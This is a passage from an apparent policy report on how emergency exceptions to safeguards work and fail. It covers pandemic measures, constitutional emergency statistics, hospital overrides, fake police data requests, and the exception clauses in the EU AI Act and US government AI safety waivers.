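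Gibbs and Javitt (2021), in *A Test of the Emergency (Use Authorization) System*, blame the delay partly on the FDA's decisions in those first weeks. They are lawyers who represented test makers and laboratories, but the inspector general largely supports their account, finding that the FDA was slow to realise how little testing the public laboratories could do. The FDA was too strict in February about tests the country urgently needed and too lax in March about tests it needed less, so urgency alone was a poor guide to which safeguard to relax.

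The policy adopted on 29 February also proved hard to end. By 30 September 2021, the FDA was still tolerating 370 laboratory tests that it had not reviewed, and had authorised 412 tests and sample collection devices. Officials told the GAO that the risks of tolerating unreviewed tests had begun to outweigh the benefits as their number grew, but the agency did not start to phase out the practice until November 2021. It also had no policy on when to begin or end such tolerance in another emergency. The GAO recommended that it write one, and HHS agreed.

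A shortage of reviewers was part of the reason. The inspector general found that the FDA had accepted every request for authorisation, many of which were poor and came from inexperienced companies, and had struggled with the workload. An agency that postpones review under an exception therefore needs enough staff to do the review later.

### From improvisation to a standing rule: the EU Data Act

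During the pandemic, European governments asked phone companies for location data to see how people were moving. The terms were mostly improvised, and the EU's Data Act of 2023 replaced them with a permanent procedure. Its Chapter V, which has applied since September 2025, sets up a two-tier system that lets public bodies demand data from private companies when they can demonstrate an "exceptional need".

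| | Public emergency | Other exceptional need |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An officially declared or determined emergency, such as an epidemic, natural disaster or major cyberattack | A specific public task set by law, such as official statistics, that the body cannot perform without the data |
| Alternatives | The body can't get the data in time by other means on equivalent terms | The body has exhausted all other means, including offering to buy the data |
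| Data | Personal data too, if other data is not enough | Non-personal data only |
| Companies covered | All sizes | Small firms are exempt |
| Payment | Free, except from small firms | Costs plus a reasonable margin |
| Time to object | Five working days | Thirty working days |

When the need is stronger, the public body can obtain more sensitive data, pay less for it and give the data holder less time to object. In both tiers, it must explain its purpose, request only the data it needs, normally publish the request and erase the data when it no longer needs it. Neither tier allows authorities to use Chapter V to investigate crimes or collect taxes, a restriction that would have prevented Singapore's difficulty with the police.

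The design improves on the pandemic notices because a company can object before it hands over the data, and an authority other than the requester can settle the dispute. However, five days is a short time for a company to judge whether a demand is proportionate. "Exceptional need" is also a weaker requirement in the lower tier, because a statistical office can claim it without an emergency.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would narrow the rule by limiting compulsory requests to needs connected with public emergencies. Negotiations were unfinished in early December 2026, so both tiers still apply. The change would stop governments from using an emergency power for routine work. It would also give a body that wants data for another purpose a reason to describe its need as part of an emergency or its aftermath, though the requirement that an emergency be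 officially declared limits this.

### Which measures ended cleanly

The table compares the pandemic measures by who could prolong them and what they left behind.

| Measure | Planned end | Who could prolong it | Actual end | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's notices | September 2020 | The health secretary | June 2022 | Sharing on other legal grounds; narrower notices |
| US telehealth policy | End of the health emergency | HHS | May 2023, plus 90 days | No special permission |
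| TraceTogether | End of the pandemic | A minister | Stood down February 2023; formally ended January 2024 | Data from one murder case |
| COVIDSafe | When no longer needed | The health minister | August 2022 | No data in the national store |
| EU certificate | June 2022 | The EU's legislature | June 2023 | The technology |
| Hydroxychloroquine authorisation | End of the declaration | HHS and the FDA | June 2020 | Ordinary prescribing |
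| Antibody tests without review | No date | The FDA | Tightened May 2020 | Tests already sold |

A fixed end date was neither necessary nor sufficient for a clean exit. England's notices had one but ran more than four times as long as planned, while Australia's COVIDSafe app had none and left the least behind. Advance instructions for ending the programme and an outsider who could check the result seem to have been more useful. Australia's law had both. England published its instructions late, and Singapore has so far offered mainly the government's assurance that it deleted the data.

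Who had to agree to an extension may also have mattered. Officials in England could renew their own power by letter and did so four times. Extending the EU certificate required a vote of the legislature, and it was extended once. With only two cases, this may be coincidence, particularly as the certificate began more than a year later, when the pandemic was closer to its end.

For medical products, independent testing did more than any expiry date to end the exceptions. RECOVERY's results and the National Cancer Institute's tests gave the FDA grounds to reverse its decisions within about three months in one case and seven weeks in the other. The 370 unreviewed laboratory tests had no comparable check and were allowed for much longer.

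These explanations are tentative because there are only seven measures and they differ in many ways. The measures are also well known, often because something went wrong or because a government was proud of them, so an abuse that drew little attention in another country would not appear among them. Much of the evidence comes from the agencies that ran the measures. A case history also cannot show what would have happened under different rules. England might have found its treatments without the notices, and a stricter FDA might have kept bad antibody tests off the market but slowed efforts to learn how far the virus had spread.

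The pandemic also had public measures of its severity, which other emergencies may lack. When infections and deaths eventually fell, it became awkward to insist that the emergency continued. There would be no such figures for a race with a rival country to build AI, just as there were none for the war on terrorism that worried Ackerman.

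## Counts and audits: how often exceptions are claimed, misused and ended

The model of urgency claims depended on how often people falsely claim an emergency. No study has measured that rate directly, but researchers have counted related figures, such as how many governments declare emergencies, how many declarations break the law, and how often hospital staff override the limits on patient records.

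### What makes governments declare

About nine in ten national constitutions set out how a government may declare a state of emergency. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt score these provisions on two scales from 0 to 1. One measures how easy an emergency is to declare, which depends on who decides, who must approve and how many grounds the constitution allows. The other measures the powers the government gains, such as suspending rights, seizing property, censoring the media or dissolving parliament.

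The pandemic was a good test because the same threat reached almost every country within weeks. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared an emergency. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) followed up to 158 countries day by day and found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency if they had more to gain from it. Their estimates imply that an extra 0.1 on the scale of gains more than doubled the odds of a declaration on any given day. How easy it was to declare one made no clear difference, although it had in their earlier work.

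They conclude that governments behaved as power-maximisers and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Their estimates don't support the second claim, since a doubling of reported infections roughly doubled the odds. They also accuse many governments of using the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media, but governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to act against journalists than those that had not.

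Their most useful result for designing exceptions is that democracies with strong decree powers were less likely to declare an emergency. Among democracies with weak decree powers, 79 per cent declared one. Among those with strong decree powers, 60 per cent did so where a declaration brought large gains and 41 per cent where it brought small ones. Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency, and India imposed a national lockdown without declaring one. Officials who have another power with fewer conditions may use that instead of an exception, much as the Royal Free called its transfer of records direct care.

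### Unlawful emergencies

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) provides the closest thing to a count of abuse. It classes 115 of 853 declarations, or about 13 per cent, as unlawful because the government declared the emergency improperly, broke the constitution's rules while it lasted, or kept it going for too long. Autocracies did this more often than democracies, and emergencies over political turmoil were unlawful more often than those over natural disasters. In a smaller group of 97 emergencies, the study also found more unlawful behaviour where the constitution accepted more grounds for declaring one.

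The 13 per cent figure measures how often governments broke the legal rules for declaring or running an emergency, not how often they made false claims. A government can follow every legal step while inventing the threat, or miss a deadline during a real disaster. The figure also depends on how many conditions the constitution sets, because a government has fewer rules to break when there are few conditions. This may partly explain why unlawful emergencies were more common where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration.

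The pandemic reversed one of these findings. In *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026), unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies and in countries with a stronger rule of law. Democratic governments may have broken more rules when they had to act quickly. Or independent courts and journalists may have exposed breaches that would have gone unnoticed elsewhere. If so, a country that improves its review of exceptions will appear to have more abuse.

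### Whether wider powers save lives

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, found that more people died in natural disasters where the constitution gave the government more emergency powers, although constitutions grant these powers on the assumption that they help governments protect people. They studied disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, adjusting for the number of people affected, national income, type of government and other factors. By their main estimate, a typical difference in powers between countries (one standard deviation) was associated with about 16 per cent more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for much of the pattern.

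The researchers suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. But they found no clear sign that the pattern was stronger where the government actually declared an emergency, as it should be if pretext were the whole explanation. Declaring an emergency had no clear effect on deaths either. Generous emergency powers may therefore partly reflect something about a country that the statistics don't capture, such as a poorly run state.

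*Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) examines whether breaking democratic standards helped against COVID-19. Research assistants scored 144 countries on seven types of violation between March and December 2020, including discrimination, police brutality, restrictions on the media and emergency measures without a time limit. Only 14 countries had no violations. Fifty-one imposed measures without a time limit, and 43 still had such measures in December.

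Countries with more violations did not report significantly fewer deaths, after adjustment for population age and health, health spending and other factors. Media restrictions were associated with fewer reported deaths, but Edgell and colleagues suspect that governments controlling the news found it easier to hide deaths. Estimates of excess mortality, which are harder to manipulate, gave broadly similar results but covered only 63 countries.

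The study counted a lockdown as a violation only if it was indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced, so it did not test whether emergency measures work in general. It also cautions that its data can't prove that violations had no effect. More violations were associated with more deaths in the third quarter of 2020 and with fewer in the fourth. But the study does undermine the claim that saving lives required governments to drop conditions such as end dates and parliamentary oversight.

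### Cause or symptom of democratic decline

Emergencies could also do damage that outlasts them. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if the risk in an ordinary year were 2 per cent, it would rise to 3.5 per cent. The estimate is also sensitive to the analysis, since an earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), gave 59 per cent for the same number of countries and the same years.

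Their measure of democracy comes from V-Dem, a research institute that collects the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), a summary by the two researchers, counts 54 episodes in which these experts saw substantial erosion or collapse. The analysis allowed for factors such as economic development and inequality. A leader's intentions are much harder to allow for, and a leader who already plans to weaken the courts has good reason to declare an emergency.

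Turkey fits both explanations. After the failed coup of 2016, President Erdoğan used emergency decrees to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. The decrees made this much easier, but Turkish democracy had already been weakening for years. The title of the 2019 version compares an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

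The pandemic helps separate the two explanations because no leader chose when it would begin. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* concludes that most states did not use formal derogations from human rights treaties to commit more violations. Derogations helped restrain abuse in states where democracy was not already declining, but not always in states where it was. Governments that notify a treaty body may already be more law-abiding, so the notice itself may not explain the restraint.

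Most pandemic violations also faded. According to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, 83 states had no violations or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, up from 48 a year earlier, and courts and parliaments in many democracies had cut back emergency measures. Bjørnskov and Voigt are less reassured by the courts' record, because dozens of lawsuits against a government can also mean that it kept trying to exceed its powers.

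On balance, emergencies probably speed up decline where leaders already want it and do less lasting damage elsewhere. An exception that has worked well under a well-meaning government has therefore not yet been tested under the kind of government it most needs to restrain.

### American emergencies that renew every year

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency expires after one year unless the president renews it by publishing a notice. The Brennan Center's June 2026 list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, includes at least 44 emergencies that the president had renewed within the previous year, 24 of which were more than ten years old.

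| Decade of declaration | Emergencies renewed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 1 | Iran |
| 1990s | 5 | Drug traffickers |
| 2000s | 9 | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 2010s | 15 | Cyberattacks from abroad |
| 2020s | 14 | Energy supply |

The total has grown. The Congressional Research Service counted 30 emergencies in effect in February 2019 (Aftergood, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, 2019). The oldest began in November 1979, when Iranian militants were holding American diplomats hostage. Iran released them in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, according to Little (2025).

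Presidents can renew a national emergency with very little explanation. The stated reason for renewing the September 2001 emergency in 2024 was that "the terrorist threat continues", according to the notice reproduced in CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that President Trump extended a national energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation. In March he renewed the emergency he had used to justify his global tariffs, a month after the Supreme Court struck the tariffs down.

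The original Act let Congress end an emergency by a vote that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled this kind of vote unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now needs two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency over the president's objection. Diamond adds that courts often refuse to review the declaration itself. Congress ended only one of the first 89 declarations on the Brennan Center's list, the one for COVID-19. Presidents revoked more than 30, though they sometimes declared a replacement.

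The length of these emergencies doesn't prove abuse. Most of them support sanctions on foreign governments, groups or individuals, and American law requires presidents to declare an emergency before imposing many such sanctions. Ending an emergency could unfreeze a warlord's bank account. Presidents may therefore be calling ordinary foreign policy an emergency because Congress gave them no other route.

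Even on that generous reading, the yearly deadline has constrained presidents as little as it constrained the French government over data retention. Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each successive renewal would make renewal harder, but it would also let a minority in Congress end sanctions that most members support.

### Routine overrides in hospitals

An exception can also become routine through thousands of small decisions. Many hospitals let staff override the limits on patient records if they enter a reason, because a doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for permission. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a month of overrides in a Norwegian hospital system. About 43 per cent of roughly 12,000 users had used the override, and they had opened the records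 of about 54 per cent of roughly 99,000 patients with it.

Røstad and Edsberg judged this too common to count as an exception. They also considered checking the log for misuse infeasible, because the log was enormous and many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases that explained nothing. Misuse, such as a nurse looking up a neighbour, would have been almost impossible to distinguish from legitimate use.

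These figures come from one hospital system two decades ago and don't measure how many overrides were improper. Most were probably legitimate, which suggests that the ordinary rules didn't fit the way staff worked. If so, the remedy is to give staff the access they regularly need and keep the override for rare cases that someone can review. An AI developer whose customers constantly request emergency access would have a similar reason to revise its standard limits.

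### Criminals who claim an emergency

Technology companies receive fake emergency requests for user data. American law allows them to give police this data without a court order if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In March 2022 Bloomberg News reported that in mid-2021 Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers posing as police officers. Criminals often send these fake requests from hacked police email accounts, so the sender's address looks genuine.

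The companies' published figures show how often they granted emergency requests at the time. Apple supplied data for 93 per cent of the 1,162 requests it received in the second half of 2020, and Meta supplied at least some data for 77 per cent of about 21,700 in the first half of 2021. The remaining 7 and 23 per cent do not measure fraud, because companies also refuse genuine requests that are incomplete or too broad, and they count successful forgeries as granted requests.

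A later figure comes from Kodex, a company that checks police requests for technology firms. In November 2024 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests Kodex had handled in a year, about 30 per cent, failed a second round of verification. This may overstate the number of false claims, because Kodex sells the service and some honest officers may have failed the check. If every failure were a false claim, 70 per cent of the requests would be true. In the earlier model, that share would barely justify relaxing a safeguard if a false claim did twice as much harm as a true one did good, and would fall well short if the harm were nine times the good.

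The main fixes are to verify the officer through a dedicated portal instead of by email address, and to call the police department on a number obtained independently. These checks take minutes and establish who is asking, but not whether anyone is in danger. A developer offering emergency access to an unfiltered model would need to check both.

### Exceptions to a pause on pathogen research

The closest precedent for a pause in AI development is probably the US government's October 2014 pause on new funding for research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for research urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

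The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, lifted the pause in December 2017. Its director, Francis Collins, said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the NIH had since allowed ten of them to proceed, according to The New York Times. Five of the ten concerned influenza and five MERS.

The funder released ten of the 21 affected projects under the exception. That share looks generous, especially since the funder itself made the decisions, but MERS was killing people at the time and scientists needed infected laboratory animals to test treatments. With so few projects, a few decisions also change the percentage a lot. A pause with an urgency exception can be much narrower in practice than its announcement suggests, though the count alone isn't enough to judge whether the ten projects were urgent.

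### What the records leave out

The counts are most consistent on renewal and routine use. An exception tends to become part of ordinary work when the same official can easily extend it or staff can invoke it with a standard phrase. The counts conflict on who abuses exceptions, since the longer record points to autocracies while the pandemic record points to democracies.

All of these counts miss secret uses of exceptions. Researchers can count states of emergency because governments announce them, and overrides because computers log them. Neither kind of record shows when an intelligence agency secretly stretches its powers or a doctor borrows a colleague's password.

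This makes it risky to compare strict systems with lax ones. Suppose two AI developers each relax a safeguard 100 times in a year. One must report every case, and the other reports only those it considers significant, say ten. The first will look ten times as permissive, although outsiders know far less about the second.

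## The exceptions written into the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains three exceptions with very different designs. Article 46 lets an authority allow a high-risk AI system into use before its conformity assessment is complete. Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition in public but permits it for a short list of aims. Article 2(3) excludes military, defence and national security uses from the Act. The table compares the three exceptions as amended in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks up the changes.

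| | Article 46 | Article 5 | Article 2(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it relaxes | Proof of safety before use | The ban on live facial recognition by police | The whole Act |
| Trigger | Exceptional reasons of four kinds | One of the listed aims | An exclusively military, defence or national security purpose |
| Decider | The national market surveillance authority | A court or independent authority | In practice, the body using the system |
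| Floor | The safety requirements for high-risk systems | Only specific people as targets; no adverse legal decision based on a match alone | None in the Act |
| Duration | A "limited period" | Set in each authorisation | Standing |
| Review | The Commission and other member states | Notice of each use; annual reports | None in the Act |
| In application since | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |

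### Article 46: use first, proof later

High-risk systems include software that ranks emergency calls, screens job applications or helps run a power grid. Their developers must manage risks, use suitable training data, allow for human oversight and make the systems accurate and secure. They prove that they have done so through the conformity assessment. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 130*, justifies use before this assessment on the ground that quick access to new technology may be crucial for health, safety and the environment.

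Suppose the flooded city wants a new system to rank its emergency calls, but the developer is only halfway through the assessment. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 46*, the ordinary route runs as follows:

1. The market surveillance authority, which polices AI products in that country, receives a request with reasons. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security, people's life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets.
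2. The authority decides whether the system meets the Act's safety requirements. If it can't conclude that the system does, it must refuse.
3. It authorises use on its own territory for a limited period, while the developer completes the assessment "without undue delay".
4. It informs the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 days, the authorisation counts as justified.
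5. If another state objects, or the Commission considers the authorisation unlawful or the finding of compliance unfounded, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved and then decides. The authority must withdraw an authorisation that the Commission finds unjustified.

In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using the system without authorisation, provided they request it during or after the use, again without undue delay. The grounds are narrower and cover only exceptional reasons of public security or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. If their request is refused, they must stop using the system immediately and discard all the results.

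Article 46 postpones the proof of safety but keeps the safety requirements. The authority therefore has to conclude that a system complies before the procedure for establishing compliance is over. If it accepts the developer's documents without checking them, it repeats the FDA's mistake with antibody tests. But a serious check might be stricter than the normal procedure, in which developers themselves assess most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act.

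The urgent route offers less protection. The police or a civil protection service can start using a system that nobody outside the service has checked, and "undue delay" could mean hours or weeks. Discarding the results also doesn't undo actions already taken, such as the software sending an ambulance to the wrong address.

Article 46 also sets no maximum length for the limited period, so a slow assessment could prolong the exception. Other member states may know too little to object within 15 days, because the authority doesn't have to share sensitive details of police operations.

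The exception covers specific high-risk systems. It doesn't release the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, from the Act's separate duties for those models. For products covered by certain other EU safety laws, such as toys and medical devices, only the exceptions in those laws apply.

### The postponement of 2026

Nobody has yet had a reason to use Article 46, because the requirements for high-risk AI have not taken effect. In July 2026 the EU passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a companion to the stalled proposal on the GDPR. This law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing, by sixteen months to 2 December 2027. The requirements for AI in products that other safety laws regulate start on 2 August 2028. The date for Article 46 did not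 change, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that obligations the new law doesn't specifically address keep their original dates.

The derogation has therefore applied since August 2026, but the requirements it covers do not apply yet. Until they do, a developer doesn't need permission to prove compliance late, so the design is untested.

The postponement relaxes far more than Article 46 could. It covers every high-risk system at once, without a showing of need in any particular case, and it suspends the requirements as well as the proof of compliance. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the text agreed in May, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. These are real obstacles, since a company can't easily prove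 that it meets an unfinished standard. But they didn't arise from an emergency, and the public bodies responsible for the preparations caused some of the delay themselves.

The new dates are fixed, and only another EU law can move them. But systems already on the market when the requirements start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Council of the European Union explains that a developer who sells a single unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly. A police force could therefore run an unassessed system for more than two years after the requirements take effect without invoking the derogation for urgent cases.

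### Article 5: permission for each use

The Act's term for live facial recognition is "real-time remote biometric identification", which also covers other physical and behavioural features. Police may use it in public places only where strictly necessary for one of these aims:

- finding specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack that is a genuine threat and either present or foreseeable;
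- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex, if the country's maximum sentence for it is at least four years.

The wording on terrorism closely follows the CJEU's condition for keeping everyone's phone records. Even for these aims, police may use the technology only if their country has passed a law that allows it. That law may permit fewer aims than the Act does, but not more.

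A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, based on objective evidence or clear indications, and limit how long it lasts, where it takes place and whom it targets. In an urgent case, police may begin without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. In urgent cases they may also register the system in an EU database after they begin, but they must still assess its effects on fundamental rights beforehand.

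Article 5 is stricter than Article 46 in several ways. Its urgent route has a deadline measured in hours, a judge or independent authority decides each request, and police must notify two regulators of every use. Those regulators report to the Commission each year, including how many requests were decided and with what result, and the Commission publishes combined figures. The figures should eventually show how often police claims fail, though an approved claim may still have been exaggerated.

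The 2026 amendments did not change these rules but added bans, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban on abuse material has an exception for uses that national law treats as legitimate. The European Parliament and Council give the examples of criminal investigations and tests of whether a system obeys the ban. Testers sometimes have to get past a safeguard to learn whether it works, so rules on AI safeguards probably need a narrow exemption of this kind.

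### Hungary's facial recognition law

Hungary gave Article 5 an early test. On 18 March 2025, six weeks after the article's ban took effect, the Hungarian parliament passed a fast-tracked law that effectively banned Pride marches, bne IntelliNews' *Opposition lights smoke flares, sings Soviet anthem in parliament* reported. Viktor Orbán's government presented the law as child protection. According to the 2025 chronology in eucrim's *Hungary*, people who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to €500, and police could use facial recognition on anyone suspected of a petty offence, including attendance.

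Critics had a strong argument that Hungary's aim did not qualify for an exception. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that the plan was illegal because police could not identify peaceful protesters in this way unless they were linked to serious crimes. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated systems, pointed out that prosecuting misdemeanours is not among the exceptions. The Act requires a listed crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, while Hungary was punishing attendance with a fine. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* argued that Hungary could not escape EU law by classifying attendance as an "infraction".

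The harder question was whether police would identify people live or afterwards. A Commission spokesperson said that legality would depend on this, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. In ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), three civil liberties groups maintained that the Hungarian law introduced real-time identification. The Act's definition of real-time identification supports their argument because it includes "limited short delays" to prevent circumvention, but it doesn't say how long a short delay is.

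If police filmed a march and searched the footage a week later, the ban would almost certainly not apply. Identifying people afterwards counts as a high-risk use, and the requirements for such uses don't start until December 2027. Yet a protester who fears being identified has much the same reason to stay at home whether the fine arrives that evening or the following week. The speed of the search is a poor measure of the harm, and basing the ban on it gives police an easy way to avoid the list of aims.

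Police banned the Budapest Pride march in June 2025, but more than 100,000 people marched anyway, according to the Washington Blade. In September, before another march in the city of Pécs, the three groups urged the Commission to open proceedings against Hungary and to ask the CJEU to suspend the law's use while any case was pending.

Orbán lost the election of April 2026. On 21 April, according to eucrim's *Hungary*, the CJEU ruled that Hungary's 2021 "child protection" law was contrary to EU law. ILGA-Europe's *Infringement ruling tests whether Magyar will put pro-EU commitments into practice* reports that the court also found breaches of the GDPR and the right to data protection. But the case concerned restrictions on portraying homosexuality and gender change to children, so it didn't settle how Article 5 applies to protests.

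Mandiner's *Karácsony Gergely fellélegezhet, az NGO-k ünnepelnek* (2026) reported that by early June the authorities had dropped charges over the earlier marches. Police didn't ban that month's Budapest Pride either, although provisions they could have used against the marchers were still in force, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). In Czene's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026), the civil liberties lawyer Szabolcs Hegyi suspected that the change of government was the reason.

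On 13 October parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the 2021 law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). The ban on marches had relied on those provisions. It is unclear whether police have also lost the power to use facial recognition for petty offences.

The closed list let critics identify the conflict within days, without having to argue about whether child protection was important enough. But it didn't stop the Hungarian parliament from passing the law, and the police seem to have changed course because of an election, so even a precise trigger needs someone willing to enforce it quickly.

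### Article 2(3): outside the Act

The Act doesn't apply to AI sold, supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. Because the exception depends only on the system's purpose, it covers a private contractor as fully as an intelligence agency. Neither has to show that a threat exists, and the Act sets no end date for the use.

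Legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the Act's national security exception contradicts the CJEU's 2020 ruling in *La Quadrature du Net*, which excluded only the state's own activities. Governments had sought nearly the same wording in a proposed privacy regulation in 2021. In her view, the court's case law ranks above the Act, so a future judgment could narrow the exception.

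The conflict may be less direct than she suggests. The 2020 ruling concerned a directive that already regulated telecoms companies. In the AI Act, the legislature chose from the outset not to regulate these uses, and the ruling doesn't clearly oblige it to.

The main argument for the exclusion is that the EU treaty leaves national security to the member states. The Act's preamble adds that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI, particularly when the AI is used in connection with lethal force. Secrecy is another reason, since registering a system or describing it to other governments could reveal what an agency can do. But a security-cleared body could review these systems confidentially, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify having no review.

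Other laws can still protect a person from unjustified surveillance, but they don't replace the AI Act's detailed requirements for testing, accuracy and human oversight. Vogiatzoglou notes that EU data protection law continues to apply when a security agency's system relies on personal data from companies or the police, and that the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't exclude national security.

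The word "exclusively" is the carve-out's main limit. If an intelligence agency and a police force both use the same face-matching system, the system has to comply with the Act. Vogiatzoglou expects that suppliers serving both would need one version that complies and another that doesn't, and she doubts the second would be profitable. She may be too optimistic, because the second version can be the same model with some restrictions switched off.

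It is also hard to tell whether a use concerns national security or ordinary public security, because terrorism and cyberattacks can threaten both. The CJEU separates the two by how serious and specific the threat is, which a developer can't know when it puts a system on the market. Security agencies and police also increasingly work together. Civil society groups fear that governments will stretch the national security label to cover border control, and Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal, in which governments invoked national security to avoid EU oversight.

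A government that wants to relax safeguards therefore has most reason to choose the exception with the fewest conditions. Article 46 requires reasons and a finding of compliance, and Article 5 requires approval from a judge or independent authority, but an agency that calls its purpose national security may not have to meet either article's conditions. If agencies had to record each system's purpose and tell a confidential reviewer before sharing the system with the police, claims of a national security purpose would be easier to check, and military AI would remain outside the rest of the Act.

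## US government waivers of AI safeguards

The EU's AI Act sets no conditions on AI used only for national security. In October 2024, by contrast, the US government adopted safety rules for AI in its own military and intelligence systems, but let officials waive some of them case by case. The White House rescinded those rules in June 2026 with an order that added a waiver for a different purpose. The rules for civilian agencies and for autonomous weapons still contain waiver clauses.

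The clauses come from four documents. The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* covered national security systems. Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), White House budget office memorandum M-25-21, covers civilian agencies. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets policy for the national security agencies, including their contracts with AI companies.

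| Part | 2024 framework (rescinded) | M-25-21 | Directive 3000.09 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a waiver relaxes | One or more safety practices for one AI application | One or more safety practices for one AI application | Most of the senior review of a weapon | The duty to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy |
| Trigger | Compliance would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, obstruct critical operations, or gravely damage national security | Compliance would increase risks to safety or rights, or obstruct critical operations | "Urgent military need" | The contract is necessary for national security |
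| Decider | The agency's chief AI officer | The agency's chief AI officer | The deputy secretary of defence | The agency, under a process its head may set up |
| Floor | A list of prohibited uses | Existing law and the practices not waived | Ordinary weapons testing and review | Existing law |
| Duration | One year, renewable | No maximum, but yearly certification | No maximum in the law on notices | One year |
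| Reporting | Department head and national security adviser within three days; yearly public count | Budget office within 30 days; public summary of each waiver | Congress's defence committees within 30 days | Two presidential advisers within 30 days |

The executive branch wrote these rules for itself. The framework, M-25-21 and NSPM-11 each state that they give the public no enforceable rights, so someone harmed by an untested system would need another law to sue under. Court challenges to these waivers like the European data retention cases are unlikely, and the waivers' value depends mostly on who decides to grant them and who finds out that they were granted.

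### The 2024 national security framework

The framework sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned some and classed others as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output was a principal basis for decisions that could seriously threaten safety, rights or national security. High-impact uses included using biometrics to track people in real time for military or police action, and labelling someone a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty.

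Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to weigh its benefits against its risks, test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and make a person accountable for the resulting decisions. Where feasible, someone who had not worked on the system had to evaluate it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

Suppose an agency had a new system for spotting suspected terrorists among arriving travellers, and received warning of an attack while realistic testing was still three months from completion. A waiver would have worked as follows:

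1. The chief AI officer, who could not delegate the decision, consulted the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials.
2. The officer assessed the risks of this particular system in this particular setting, and put in writing why testing it first would, for instance, create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.
3. The waiver set aside the test but left the other practices in place.
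4. The officer told the agency's leaders immediately, and within three days gave the department head and the president's national security adviser the scope, the reasons and the evidence.
5. The waiver lasted a year at most. The officer could renew it or revoke it early, and had to reassess it if conditions changed significantly.

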